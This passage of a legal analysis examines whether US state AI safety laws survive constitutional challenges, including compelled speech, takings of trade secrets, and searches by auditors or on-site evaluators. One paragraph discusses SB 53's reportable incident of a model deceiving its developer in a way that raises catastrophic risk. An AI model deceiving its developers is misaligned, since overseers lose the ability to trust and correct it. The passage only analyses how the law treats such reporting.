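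The training-data summaries in AB 2013 mostly require facts a developer can look up. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to explain, among other things, how it would decide that a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and two competent developers could disagree about that after seeing the same test results. This makes the requirement harder for the state to defend. The lenient *Zauderer* test covers only factual, uncontroversial disclosures, so opinions usually fall outside it. Courts are also less willing to treat opinions as commercial speech, and the state normally faces strict scrutiny when it compels speech that isn't commercial.

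Sokhansanj and Arnold see a pattern in the recent cases, in which judges seem warier of disclosures that suggest a product is harmful than of those that only explain how it works. This pattern would count against a law that makes a company write about how its product might kill people, though it is not a formal rule.

### Two rulings from 2024

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned AB 587, a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year to the attorney general, who would publish the reports. Companies had to state whether their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism, misinformation and harassment, and provide any definitions. They also had to explain how they enforced their rules and report how many posts they had flagged or removed.

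The Ninth Circuit held that these reports were not commercial speech, because they would reveal a company's views on how to treat controversial speech. Companies had to describe their practices using categories the state had chosen. A company could answer that it had no definition of hate speech, but this did not change the court's conclusion. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that California could have informed users with a narrower rule, such as one asking companies whether they moderated a category without making them define it. California gave up the contested provisions in a 2025 settlement.

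*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. Before offering a new online service that children were likely to use, a business had to write a report identifying the service's risks to children, including exposure to harmful or potentially harmful content, and make a plan with a timetable for reducing those risks. The Ninth Circuit objected that businesses would have to give opinions about which content harms children and then act as the state's censors. Applying strict scrutiny, the court pointed to alternatives such as encouraging voluntary content filters and educating parents.

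Both laws were about what other people say online, while SB 53 is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In *NetChoice*, the court said that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might not be a problem. California can therefore distinguish both cases from SB 53, but the distinction became less convincing in November 2026, when the same court blocked a risk-reporting law that had nothing to do with online content.

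### The climate disclosure ruling

California passed two climate disclosure laws in 2023. SB 253 makes companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 makes companies with more than $500 million in revenue publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change and what they are doing about them. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024.

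Judge Otis Wright refused in August 2025 to block either of California's climate disclosure laws, SB 253 and SB 261. According to Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2025), he found that SB 253 required factual information and SB 261 required subjective predictions, but he treated both as commercial speech.

The Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 on 18 November 2025, six weeks before the first reports were due, and left SB 253 in force. It issued no opinion, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) pointed out that the order did not show whether the judges expected the Chamber to win or simply wanted to pause the law during the appeal. The challengers had also asked the Supreme Court to intervene, but withdrew that request after the order, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States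 of America v. Sanchez*.

The full opinion in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, issued on 9 November 2026, treated the two parts of SB 253 differently. By the standard definitions, "Scope 1" covers a company's direct emissions, "Scope 2" covers emissions from the energy it buys, and "Scope 3" covers emissions by its suppliers, customers and others in its value chain.

| Requirement | Type of speech | Test | Result |
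|---|---|---|---|
| SB 253, Scopes 1 and 2 | Commercial | Intermediate scrutiny | Probably lawful; stays in force |
| SB 253, Scope 3 | Not commercial | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |
| SB 261, climate risk reports | Not commercial | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional in full |

The Ninth Circuit treated the Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations and matter to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court's comparison of the figures to "product warnings in capital markets". The court added that no company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. It also credited studies finding that such mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. It did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied, which left open one of the main questions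 in xAI's appeal.

The Scope 3 requirement failed because it concerns the conduct of other businesses. A company would have to collect figures from its suppliers or estimate them from industry averages, and the court doubted that either method would be accurate enough to justify the burden.

The reasoning on SB 261 is the most relevant to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should influence their strategy. The court considered these value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject, which companies had to express within a framework set by the state. California also failed to show that the reports would reduce emissions. The judges thought the state had less restrictive options,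 including incentives for voluntary disclosure and direct limits on emissions.

All three judges, appointed by Presidents Obama, George W. Bush and Trump respectively, agreed about SB 261 (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). They split over Scopes 1 and 2. Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked all of SB 253. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), he thought that emissions figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. His view is close to xAI's position on training data.

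The ruling is preliminary, and both sides can still present more evidence. Wright must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. The parties had until 23 November to ask the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and the Supreme Court could also take it.

Atkins reported that the judges who heard xAI's appeal nine days after *Sanchez* cited a climate decision, presumably that one. *Sanchez* helps California defend AB 2013, because a training-data summary is a lot like an emissions figure, but it makes parts of SB 53 harder to defend.

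### The safety framework

The framework duty is easiest to defend where it requires a company to publish a policy it already has, because the policy's existence and contents are matters of fact. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the *X Corp.* opinion suggested a state could require social media companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. The leading developers were publishing frameworks before SB 53, so they would have trouble arguing that the law makes them reveal something new. Their strongest challenges would be to any of the ten required topics that their frameworks had left out. For example, a company that had never published a view on the dangers of using its own models internally now has to form one and post it.

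The requirement to write a policy in the first place is more questionable. In *NetChoice*, the Ninth Circuit objected to making companies create reports that would not have existed without the law. California could answer that the framework is mainly a rule about conduct, because the company has to follow it. Governments often require safety plans. Federal rules require plants that handle dangerous chemicals to file plans that include a worst-case accident, and hardly anyone would call this compelled opinion. But those plants must also meet detailed safety standards. SB 53 sets almost none and lets each developer choose its own safeguards, which makes the law easier to comply with but also makes it look more like a regulation of speech.

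The state's definition of catastrophic risk creates a further problem, because both *X Corp.* and *Sanchez* objected to companies having to answer in the state's terms. California's definition is fairly neutral compared with disputed labels such as "hate speech" and "misinformation", because it relies on numbers of casualties and dollars of damage. A developer doesn't have to agree that a catastrophe is likely, and can add that it worries more about other dangers. But a developer that regards loss of control over an AI system as a distraction from more immediate harms, as some people do, still has to address it.

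California would probably stress that developers choose what their frameworks say, and can even write that they consider the risk remote. SB 53 differs in this way from laws that dictate a script, such as the notice in *NIFLA*. But that difference probably isn't enough to win, because companies also chose their own answers under SB 261 and both of the laws blocked in 2024. The court objected that companies had to take a position at all.

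A better argument for the state is that SB 53 concerns the developer's own product, whereas SB 261 concerned how outside events would affect a business. A safety framework covers what a company's models can do and how the company controls them, so it is closer to the Scope 1 and 2 figures. Customers and investors have reasons to care about this information.

The comparison is imperfect, though. If someone uses a model to build a weapon, the harm depends partly on the conduct of someone outside the company, as Scope 3 emissions do. The people at risk are mostly bystanders, not customers deciding whether to buy. A model that a company uses only internally isn't for sale, so describing its dangers has little to do with any transaction except investment in the company.

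If a court applied strict scrutiny, California would easily show a compelling interest, since the law aims to prevent mass deaths. Narrow tailoring would be harder to show. In *Sanchez*, the state had studies showing that Scope 1 and 2 reporting reduced emissions, but it had no such evidence for the other requirements. California would struggle to find comparable studies of a law that has been in force for less than a year.

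A challenger would also propose alternatives, as the Chamber did:

- **Voluntary publication.** The legislature anticipated this one by finding that not all of the large developers' voluntary reporting was consistent or sufficient.
- **Direct safety standards.** These would restrict speech less but restrict developers much more. California could reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good ones, though a court might not accept difficulty as an excuse for compelling speech.
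- **Confidential filing.** This is the hardest to answer, because SB 53 already uses it for some risk assessments. The state's best reply is that officials may lack the expertise to find the flaws in a framework, while outside researchers can only criticise what they can read.

Under current Ninth Circuit precedent, a court could well apply strict scrutiny to the parts of the framework duty that require predictions, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and California would then probably lose. The parts that require descriptions of current practice, such as how a company protects model weights or uses outside assessors, are less vulnerable. New York's law is slightly more vulnerable than California's because it requires developers to describe each topic "in detail."

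### Transparency reports and summaries of risk assessments

The requirement to publish a basic transparency report should survive a challenge. Details such as a model's release date and supported languages are uncontroversial facts about a product that developers want people to use. A court could uphold the requirement under either *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson*.

Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and these summaries mix facts with opinions. A company might report that it tested whether a model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, that the model did no better than a search engine, and that an outside laboratory ran the test. These statements describe what has already happened with the company's own product, much as an emissions figure does. If the company then concludes that the model poses no material risk of catastrophe, it is making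 a prediction, and the reasoning on SB 261 becomes relevant.

The wording of SB 53 helps the state because it asks a developer to summarize the assessments it carried out under its own framework and give the results, rather than answer a new question from the state. California could argue that even a developer's conclusion is therefore a kind of fact, because the developer did reach it. A challenger would reply that the developer carried out the assessment only because the law made it adopt a framework. That reply is strongest for a developer that would not otherwise have run any tests.

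California could also interpret this part of the law narrowly, treating a list of tests, scores and outside evaluators as a sufficient summary. That would make the provision much easier to defend, but readers would have to draw their own conclusions from the scores, which specialists could probably do but most customers could not.

The state should also choose its stated purpose carefully. In *Sanchez*, California argued that its climate laws would prevent companies from misleading the public about their environmental records. The court rejected that argument because the evidence did not show that companies routinely misled people when they discussed climate change. If California defends SB 53 as a remedy for misleading safety claims, it will need evidence that developers make such claims.

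### The ban on false statements

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk restricts speech instead of compelling it, so *X Corp.*, *NetChoice* and *Sanchez* are less relevant. The ban covers exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurance, so it is hard to argue that it discriminates against one viewpoint.

Under *Central Hudson*, the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. If a developer told business customers that a model had passed a weapons test it had failed, California could penalise the company without much constitutional difficulty.

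But the ban could also apply outside advertising and sales, to an essay by a chief executive or evidence to a legislature about whether AI is dangerous, and courts protect that kind of speech much more strongly. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, and a majority of the justices agreed that the First Amendment can protect false statements. A developer would have a reasonable as-applied challenge if California penalised it for something it said in a political debate. A facial challenge would be much weaker, because so many uses of the ban are ordinary consumer protection.

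Opinions about risk are hard to call false. Investors face the same problem when they sue over a company's optimistic statements. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. A court could interpret SB 53 the same way, and the law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith supports that reading.

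The ban makes the publishing duties somewhat harder to defend, because a developer has to publish its views on catastrophic risk and can then face a penalty if the state considers them misleading. A cautious lawyer would therefore make the document as vague as the law allows.

### Reports that only officials see

The objection to incident reports is weaker. Under SB 53, a report to California's Office of Emergency Services gives the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Most of this content is factual. The public doesn't see the report, so nobody will mistake it for the company's own message, and the company doesn't have to argue against itself in front of its customers.

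A disclosure rule can still raise a First Amendment problem when the state keeps the information confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors. The state was supposed to keep the names secret, but it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online. The Court held that a disclosure can discourage people from supporting a cause even if only the government receives it. It applied exacting scrutiny, which requires a substantial relation between the disclosure and an important government interest, and a rule narrowly tailored to that interest. The rule failed this test because California collected donor lists from tens of thousands of charities and hardly ever used them to start an investigation.

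A developer would have trouble using that decision against incident reports. It concerned freedom of association, and a report about stolen model weights doesn't expose anyone's political supporters. The duty to report is also much better targeted, because it applies only after something has gone badly wrong. In the charity case, the Court said that California could have asked for a donor list when it had a reason to investigate, but a state can't ask about an AI incident it doesn't know about. Incident reports would probably pass even exacting scrutiny, and a court might apply a more lenient test. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings to a regulator, and distinguished such reports from compelled public speech.

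The hardest incident to report is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, because the company must judge whether the deception was serious enough before it knows whether it has to report it. This difficulty mainly concerns whether the law is clear enough, and has little bearing on whether the company has to express an opinion it doesn't hold.

The confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use are more vulnerable to challenge than incident reports because they contain judgments. The main precedent against them is *NetChoice*, where the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny even though the reports on risks to children were also confidential. California could cite that opinion's passage on other kinds of risk and note that *Sanchez* concerned reports for the public. It could add that SB 53 requires only summaries of assessments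 the company has made, so a developer that has reached no conclusion about a danger doesn't have to form one for the state.

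## Can a government demand trade secrets, audits and access to a developer's premises?

A government can demand a good deal of information from a frontier developer if it keeps trade secrets confidential and lets the developer take objections to a judge before facing a penalty. Stationing officials permanently on a developer's premises would be much harder to defend, at least while developers need no licence to operate.

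The Constitution limits such demands in two ways. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and it protects a company's offices and records as well as people's homes. Both bind the states as well as the federal government.

### When forced disclosure is a taking

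Information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't know it. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that a company can more easily claim trade secret protection for specific instructions, such as a recipe, than for a general description, because a rival can copy a recipe directly.

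AI companies depend on trade secrets more than most companies do. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that a mathematical process produces model weights, so they lack the human author that copyright requires, and that patents don't cover abstract ideas such as a new algorithm. Much of the progress in AI comes from better data and accumulated know-how, which only trade secret law protects.

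The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) research data to register its pesticides. It objected to a law that let the agency use the data to assess competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Court held that whether this was a taking depended on the confidentiality rules in force when Monsanto submitted the data.

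| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said at the time | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would keep designated trade secrets confidential | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could use and disclose data on stated terms | No |

In the last period, Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in exchange for permission to sell its products. Even for the middle period, the Court refused to block the law, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards.

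Courts divide takings into two types. In a *per se* taking, the government appropriates property outright or destroys all its economic value, and the owner is entitled to payment without any balancing of factors. For other regulations, courts decide whether a taking has occurred by weighing three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): how much the owner loses, whether the rule upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action.

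A developer's best precedent is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts made tobacco companies report the ingredients of each brand and allowed officials to publish them. The federal appeals court for most of New England blocked the law. According to Musser, this is the only time a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought publication was a *per se* taking because it destroys a secret completely. The other applied the *Penn Central* test and wanted the state to show more than a possible public benefit.

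The Ninth Circuit was less sympathetic to the drug manufacturers in the Oregon price-reporting case, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Judges Koh and Bea disagreed about free speech, but both rejected the manufacturers' takings claim. Oregon's agency may publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it. By the manufacturers' count, companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023, and the agency had never published one.

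The court applied *Penn Central* and found that none of the three factors favoured the manufacturers. According to FindLaw's summary, the court reasoned that companies in a highly regulated industry should expect some disclosure, and that not every disclosure would destroy a secret's whole value. Bea would have struck down part of the law on free speech grounds, but agreed on this claim because Oregon's trade secret law had long contained a public-interest exception.

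In its brief supporting the manufacturers' petition to the Supreme Court, xAI warned that this reasoning would let states take secrets from any company in a highly regulated industry, and used its own training data as an example. The manufacturers ask whether such companies "categorically lack" reasonable expectations in their trade secrets, according to SCOTUSblog (2026). In January, Justice Kagan granted a related application, No. 25A806, which only sought more time to file the petition, according to the Supreme Court's docket, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026). On 22 June, the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case, according to Moreno (2026) in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*. They do this for only about a dozen petitions a year, according to Morgan (2026) in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals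 Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, a commentary from a group that opposes the law. The justices do not appear to have decided yet.

### Why xAI's takings claim failed at the first stage

xAI told Judge Bernal that its secrets were the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods of cleaning them. It described its precautions in detail, including confidentiality agreements, access limited by role and time, and simulated security breaches. Those precautions show that xAI tries to keep information secret, but not that any particular piece of information is valuable because rivals don't have it.

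Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but found that xAI had not identified one. PPC Land (2026) reports that xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies' datasets overlap. xAI did not allege there that its datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Ninth Circuit precedent requires a company to describe a secret precisely enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in the field. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

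xAI also had a problem with the remedy it wanted. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, Bernal noted that the company could bring an inverse condemnation suit, in which an owner demands payment for property the government has already taken. The wiki overstates the free speech part of his order, so it is a weak source, but the point fits Supreme Court precedent. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Court said that judges have no basis for blocking a taking if the owner has an adequate way to get compensation later.

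xAI replied that AB 2013 provides no means of paying anyone. That may not matter if California's ordinary courts can order payment, though it is unclear how they would value a training dataset. xAI's best authority is *PhRMA v. Williams* (2023), in which a federal appeals court in the Midwest let drug manufacturers seek an order against a Minnesota law that made them give away insulin, because otherwise they would have had to sue for compensation again and again. AB 2013 requires a new summary with every substantial update, so xAI could make a similar argument. But the insulin manufacturers lost something each time they filled an order, whereas a company can lose a particular secret only once.

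Bernal based the conclusion on the complaint "as pled", according to Chambers, so xAI can try again with better evidence. It could show the judge, under seal, a data source or mixture that its rivals don't use, and explain what it cost to develop and how a competitor could exploit it. Courts already issue protective orders for training data in copyright cases, as xAI pointed out.

xAI would also have to show that AB 2013 requires it to publish that information. In Hattingh's example, a developer with a new rule for filtering data could disclose that it filters its datasets without revealing the rule. Sokhansanj adds that if the attorney general accepts summaries as general as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI will have to explain why publishing a similar one would hurt it more. A letter from the attorney general demanding the names of confidential data suppliers would probably help xAI's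 case more than anything in its complaint.

The expectations factor is xAI's strongest, at least for its older models. xAI began developing its datasets in early 2023, about a year before AB 2013 was introduced, and the law applies retroactively. *Monsanto* suggests dividing the claim by date, because a developer that assembled a dataset after the governor signed the law in September 2024 knew it would have to describe that dataset. Hattingh responds that even in 2023 no developer could reasonably assume that such a new industry would stay unregulated. That argument is fair but weaker than Oregon's, because drug manufacturers had been heavily regulated for decades and Oregon at least gave trade secrets some protection.

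The same disclosure can both help and harm the public, which bears on the character of the government's action. Hattingh says that knowing where training data came from can help outsiders judge whether someone might have planted harmful examples in it, but Musser says that even high-level information about data collection can help an attacker plant them. Hattingh also accepts that disclosure to regulators alone might meet some of the public's need. xAI therefore has better legal arguments than the drug manufacturers had, but so far it has not identified a secret to which those arguments apply.

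### Redaction and promises of secrecy

The redaction clauses in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 remove most of the takings problem. Sokhansanj calls redaction a safety valve. Hattingh thinks SB 53 and the RAISE Act are also safer than AB 2013 because preventing mass deaths is a stronger public interest than helping customers compare products. A developer could still sue if the state rejected a redaction and insisted on publication, but only over the disputed passage.

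Confidential reports to officials are similar, because a secret remains a secret if officials don't disclose it. But the promise of confidentiality limits what a state can do later. If California repealed the public-records exemption and published old reports, the developers that filed them would be in the same position as Monsanto between 1972 and 1978.

Musser suggests that a legislature can avoid a takings claim by not promising confidentiality, at least where a company submits information to obtain a benefit such as a licence. Some scholars think that would defeat any such claim. Others argue that the government can't make a company give up its property in return for a licence. A law without confidentiality would also encourage developers to write down as little as possible.

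If a law has to make real trade secrets public, it would be better to include a procedure for compensating their owners. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a scheme that sent disputes about payment to arbitration first. Musser argues that such a procedure would make a court unlikely to strike down the whole law and would give developers with genuine losses a way to claim compensation.

### When a demand for information is a search

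Officials can seek information by ordering a company to produce it or by going to look for it themselves. Such an order is usually an administrative subpoena, a written demand for documents that an agency issues without a judge's approval. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the agency must have authority to investigate, the demand must be reasonably definite, and the information must be relevant. The agency does not need to suspect a violation, but the company can ask a court to review the demand before facing any penalty for refusing.

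Government inspectors normally need a warrant to enter a business's premises if the owner objects. The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that even workplace safety inspectors need one. This warrant is easier to get than a criminal warrant because the agency can rely on a neutral plan for choosing which businesses to inspect and needs no evidence against the particular business.

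In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down on its face a Los Angeles law that required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. Hotel owners who refused could be arrested, and the Court held that they must first have an opportunity to have a neutral decision-maker consider their objections. The Court did not think this would burden the police much, because an officer could issue a subpoena on the spot and, if there was reason to fear tampering, guard the register until a hearing.

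A demand for information may violate the Fourth Amendment if it covers too much, even if the company can seek review before complying. New York City passed an ordinance requiring home-rental platforms to hand over detailed information about their hosts and listings every month. In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), a federal trial judge issued a preliminary ruling that blocked the ordinance before it took effect. The judge found that the platforms had a Fourth Amendment interest in their records and that the city was demanding them wholesale, without any connection to particular suspected violations. Governments do collect some information routinely, and in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed the federal government to make banks report large cash transactions. That requirement was limited to certain transactions, however, while New York's ordinance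 covered most of a company's customer database.

### Could frontier AI be a closely regulated industry?

The main exception to the warrant requirement is for closely regulated industries, whose owners can expect little privacy from inspectors. *New York v. Burger* (1987) concerned a junkyard that police searched for stolen car parts. The Supreme Court allowed warrantless inspections of such businesses on three conditions:

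- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry;
- inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work;
- the law itself does the job of a warrant, by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting their time, place and scope.

*Patel* made it harder for a new industry to qualify as closely regulated. The Court said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards. Hotels did not count, even though they needed licences and had to follow hygiene rules, because nothing about running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public.

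A state would argue that frontier AI does pose such a risk, since the safety laws exist to prevent catastrophes. It could also cite *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), in which the Supreme Court treated how long the government had regulated an industry as relevant but not decisive. The Court reasoned that otherwise inspectors would always need a warrant in a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power.

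Nuclear plants operate under federal licences and detailed safety rules, but frontier developers mostly write the safety rules they have to follow, and no state requires a safety licence to train a model. Under the law as of December 2026, a court would probably not treat frontier AI as closely regulated. The argument for doing so would be much stronger if there were binding technical standards and a licensing system.

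The government would still have to explain why it couldn't get a warrant first. Inspectors looking for stolen car parts need surprise because a junkyard can move the parts in an hour. A regulator that wants last month's safety tests can order the developer to preserve them while it seeks a warrant. Surprise might be more useful if the regulator suspected a company of secretly running a dangerous model on its own servers.

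The Ninth Circuit used the phrase "highly regulated" in the Oregon case for a different purpose, to decide whether a company should have expected disclosure. But new, detailed AI safety rules would weaken developers' position under both doctrines, because a company operating under such rules can expect less secrecy from the public and less privacy from inspectors.

### Incident reports and subpoenas

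Incident reports are the least intrusive demand. The state learns about one event and keeps the report confidential, so a developer would struggle to show that it had lost a trade secret. The Fourth Amendment objection is also weak. *Morton Salt* concerned an order to file written reports, and an incident report resembles a bank's notice of a large cash payment more than a copy of Airbnb's database. The objection would become serious if a state instead ordered developers to continually send it all users' conversations or every internal test log.

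One possible weakness is that a developer must report within days and has no procedure for contesting the demand first. The attorney general must go to court to collect a penalty, so a judge will consider the objection before the company pays anything, a protection the hotel owners in *Patel* lacked. But a developer that refuses in good faith and then loses could still owe the full penalty, which might deter it from objecting. A legislature could fix this by letting the company file a short sealed notice, ask a judge for a quick ruling, and avoid any penalty while the judge decides. For an incident that endangers lives, the state could reasonably require the report first.

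A subpoena for documents, like the one California served on OpenAI, makes the company hand over more, but it comes with the review that *Patel* requires. A developer can negotiate its scope or ask a court to narrow or cancel it. Trade secrecy is not usually a complete defence, because the court can order the state to keep the documents confidential. A demand for records about one incident would normally be valid, but a demand for every message about safety since the company's founding might not be.

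Model weights would be a harder case. They are probably the most valuable thing a developer owns, and keeping a copy on a government server creates another opportunity for theft. A judge could accept that the weights are relevant and still make the agency test the model on the developer's own computers. Statutes can encourage this by requiring the agency to use the form of access that exposes the weights least while still letting it answer its question.

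### Third-party audits

The yearly audit in Illinois's SB 315 gives an outsider much broader access than a subpoena usually would. The trade group Chamber of Progress objected that the bill would make companies "expose sensitive systems to untested auditors", according to the law firm Akerman. But Akerman lists compelled speech, vagueness and interstate commerce as the most likely grounds for a challenge, and omits property and searches.

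The developer chooses its auditor, and a well-drafted contract, with the precautions the Act allows, should preserve its trade secrets. The larger risk is a leak, or an auditor that learns one developer's methods and then works for a competitor. The ban on auditors with a financial interest in the developer doesn't address that. A state could add a duty of confidentiality with penalties, and a waiting period before an auditor's staff can join a rival company.

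A developer might also argue that the audit is a search under the Fourth Amendment. Illinois can't avoid the Amendment just by using a private firm, because the Supreme Court held in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) that a private company's search can count as the government's if the government encouraged or required it. But the audit covers only whether the developer has complied with the Act, and the attorney general has to sue to penalise a refusal. It looks less like a police search than like the yearly financial audits that US securities law has required of public companies for decades. A challenger would answer that those companies chose to sell shares to the public, while a frontier developer becomes subject to SB 315 by being large and training a powerful model.

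The lack of accepted audit standards makes this objection somewhat stronger. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, complained that Illinois had not yet established standards or qualified evaluators. Without them, two auditors could interpret the Act's phrase "reasonably necessary" differently and demand very different things. The state has until 2028 to publish a list of the records an auditor normally needs. It could also let a developer take a disputed request to a judge or independent arbitrator, without being penalized while the dispute is pending.

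A challenge would be more likely to succeed if the state chose the auditor. An outsider whom the company can't refuse has something close to a right to enter its property, and the Supreme Court has been strict about such rights since 2021.

### Government evaluators inside a company

*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California rule that let union organisers onto farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that this was a *per se* taking because California had appropriated the owners' right to exclude people from their farms, even though the organisers could come for only part of the day and part of the year.

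The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would station government evaluators inside frontier developers, where they would be present far more often than the union organisers in *Cedar Point*. Whether a court would call this a taking depends on the exceptions set out in that case. An isolated entry is at most a trespass. An entry the owner never had a right to refuse, such as a lawful search, is not a taking either. And the government can require access as a condition of a benefit such as a permit, licence or registration, if the access is related to the benefit and roughly proportionate to the risk. The Court expected ordinary health and safety inspections to pass this test easily.

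Evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities are much closer to safety inspectors than to union organisers. Continuous presence is unusual, but federal inspectors have permanent offices at nuclear power plants, and others work inside slaughterhouses every day. Those businesses can't operate without federal approval, though, and accept the inspectors as part of it. A frontier developer needs no such approval, so the government would have no obvious benefit to offer in return for access.

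The government can't solve this by calling permission to do business a benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected that argument in a case about farmers who had to hand over part of their raisin crop to sell the rest. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* because pesticides, unlike raisins, are dangerous. A government would argue that a model capable of helping someone build a weapon should be treated like a pesticide. It would still need to offer a license or another real benefit, such as a government contract, and a licensing system could raise separate free speech objections.

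Placing government evaluators inside a company also raises a Fourth Amendment problem, because a judge can issue a warrant for an inspection but hardly for an official to be stationed there indefinitely. Without the company's consent, the government would probably have to show that frontier AI is closely regulated and that the law limits evaluators' discretion as *Burger* requires. A statute that let evaluators read anything at any time would probably fail. One that specified which systems they could test, what hours they could work and what they could use the results for would have a better chance, especially if the company could take disputes to a judge.

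A taking is lawful if the government pays for it, so a compensation clause would deal with most of the property problem. Any government could easily afford the rent on a few evaluators' desks. Compensation for trade secrets would be much higher if an evaluator leaked them or took them to a competitor, so the statute would also need confidentiality rules and limits on where evaluators could work next.

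Remote testing would avoid much of the difficulty. If evaluators query a model over a secure connection from a government office, nobody enters the company's premises, and *Cedar Point* is far less relevant. The company could still object that the tests are an unreasonable search or expose its secrets, and evaluators would see less of how it uses its models internally. But a government that wanted to test what a particular model can do would have to explain why its evaluators needed to be on site.

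## Can a government block training or release, or dictate security measures?

A government can probably block the release of a model it finds dangerous if the law concerns what the model can do, sets clear standards and lets the developer go to court quickly. Courts are even more likely to uphold requirements that developers protect their model weights or keep a way to shut their models down. A rule that let officials approve or refuse each release as they saw fit would be much more vulnerable to challenge, because a court might treat it as a prior restraint, meaning a rule that forbids speech in advance or requires official permission for it.

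That objection works only if training or releasing a model is speech, and no US court appears to have decided whether it is. If it isn't, these duties are ordinary product regulation, which courts uphold if it has any rational basis.

### The bans that California and New York dropped

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, contained most of these duties. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill required a developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. It also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or similar harm. An earlier draft, described in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, let developers either certify that they had reasonably ruled out the most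 hazardous capabilities or take precautions against their use.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people would use them. SB 53, which he signed a year later, relies on safety frameworks instead and has no release ban or shutdown requirement. New York took a similar approach. The original RAISE Act would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendment removed the ban.

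The replacements are easier to comply with, but they are not clearly safer from a First Amendment challenge. Under the reasoning of *Sanchez*, the climate disclosure case, a state might find it easier to defend a ban on releasing dangerous models than a duty to publish opinions about them, unless releasing a model is itself speech.

### What courts have decided about code

Lawyers who argue that releasing a model is speech usually start with three appeals from around 2000, which they sum up as "code is speech". The cases concern source code, the text that programmers write and people can read, and object code, the version that a computer runs. In February 2026, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey reviewed all three in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026) and concluded that they don't protect all code.

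| Case | Code at issue | Holding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
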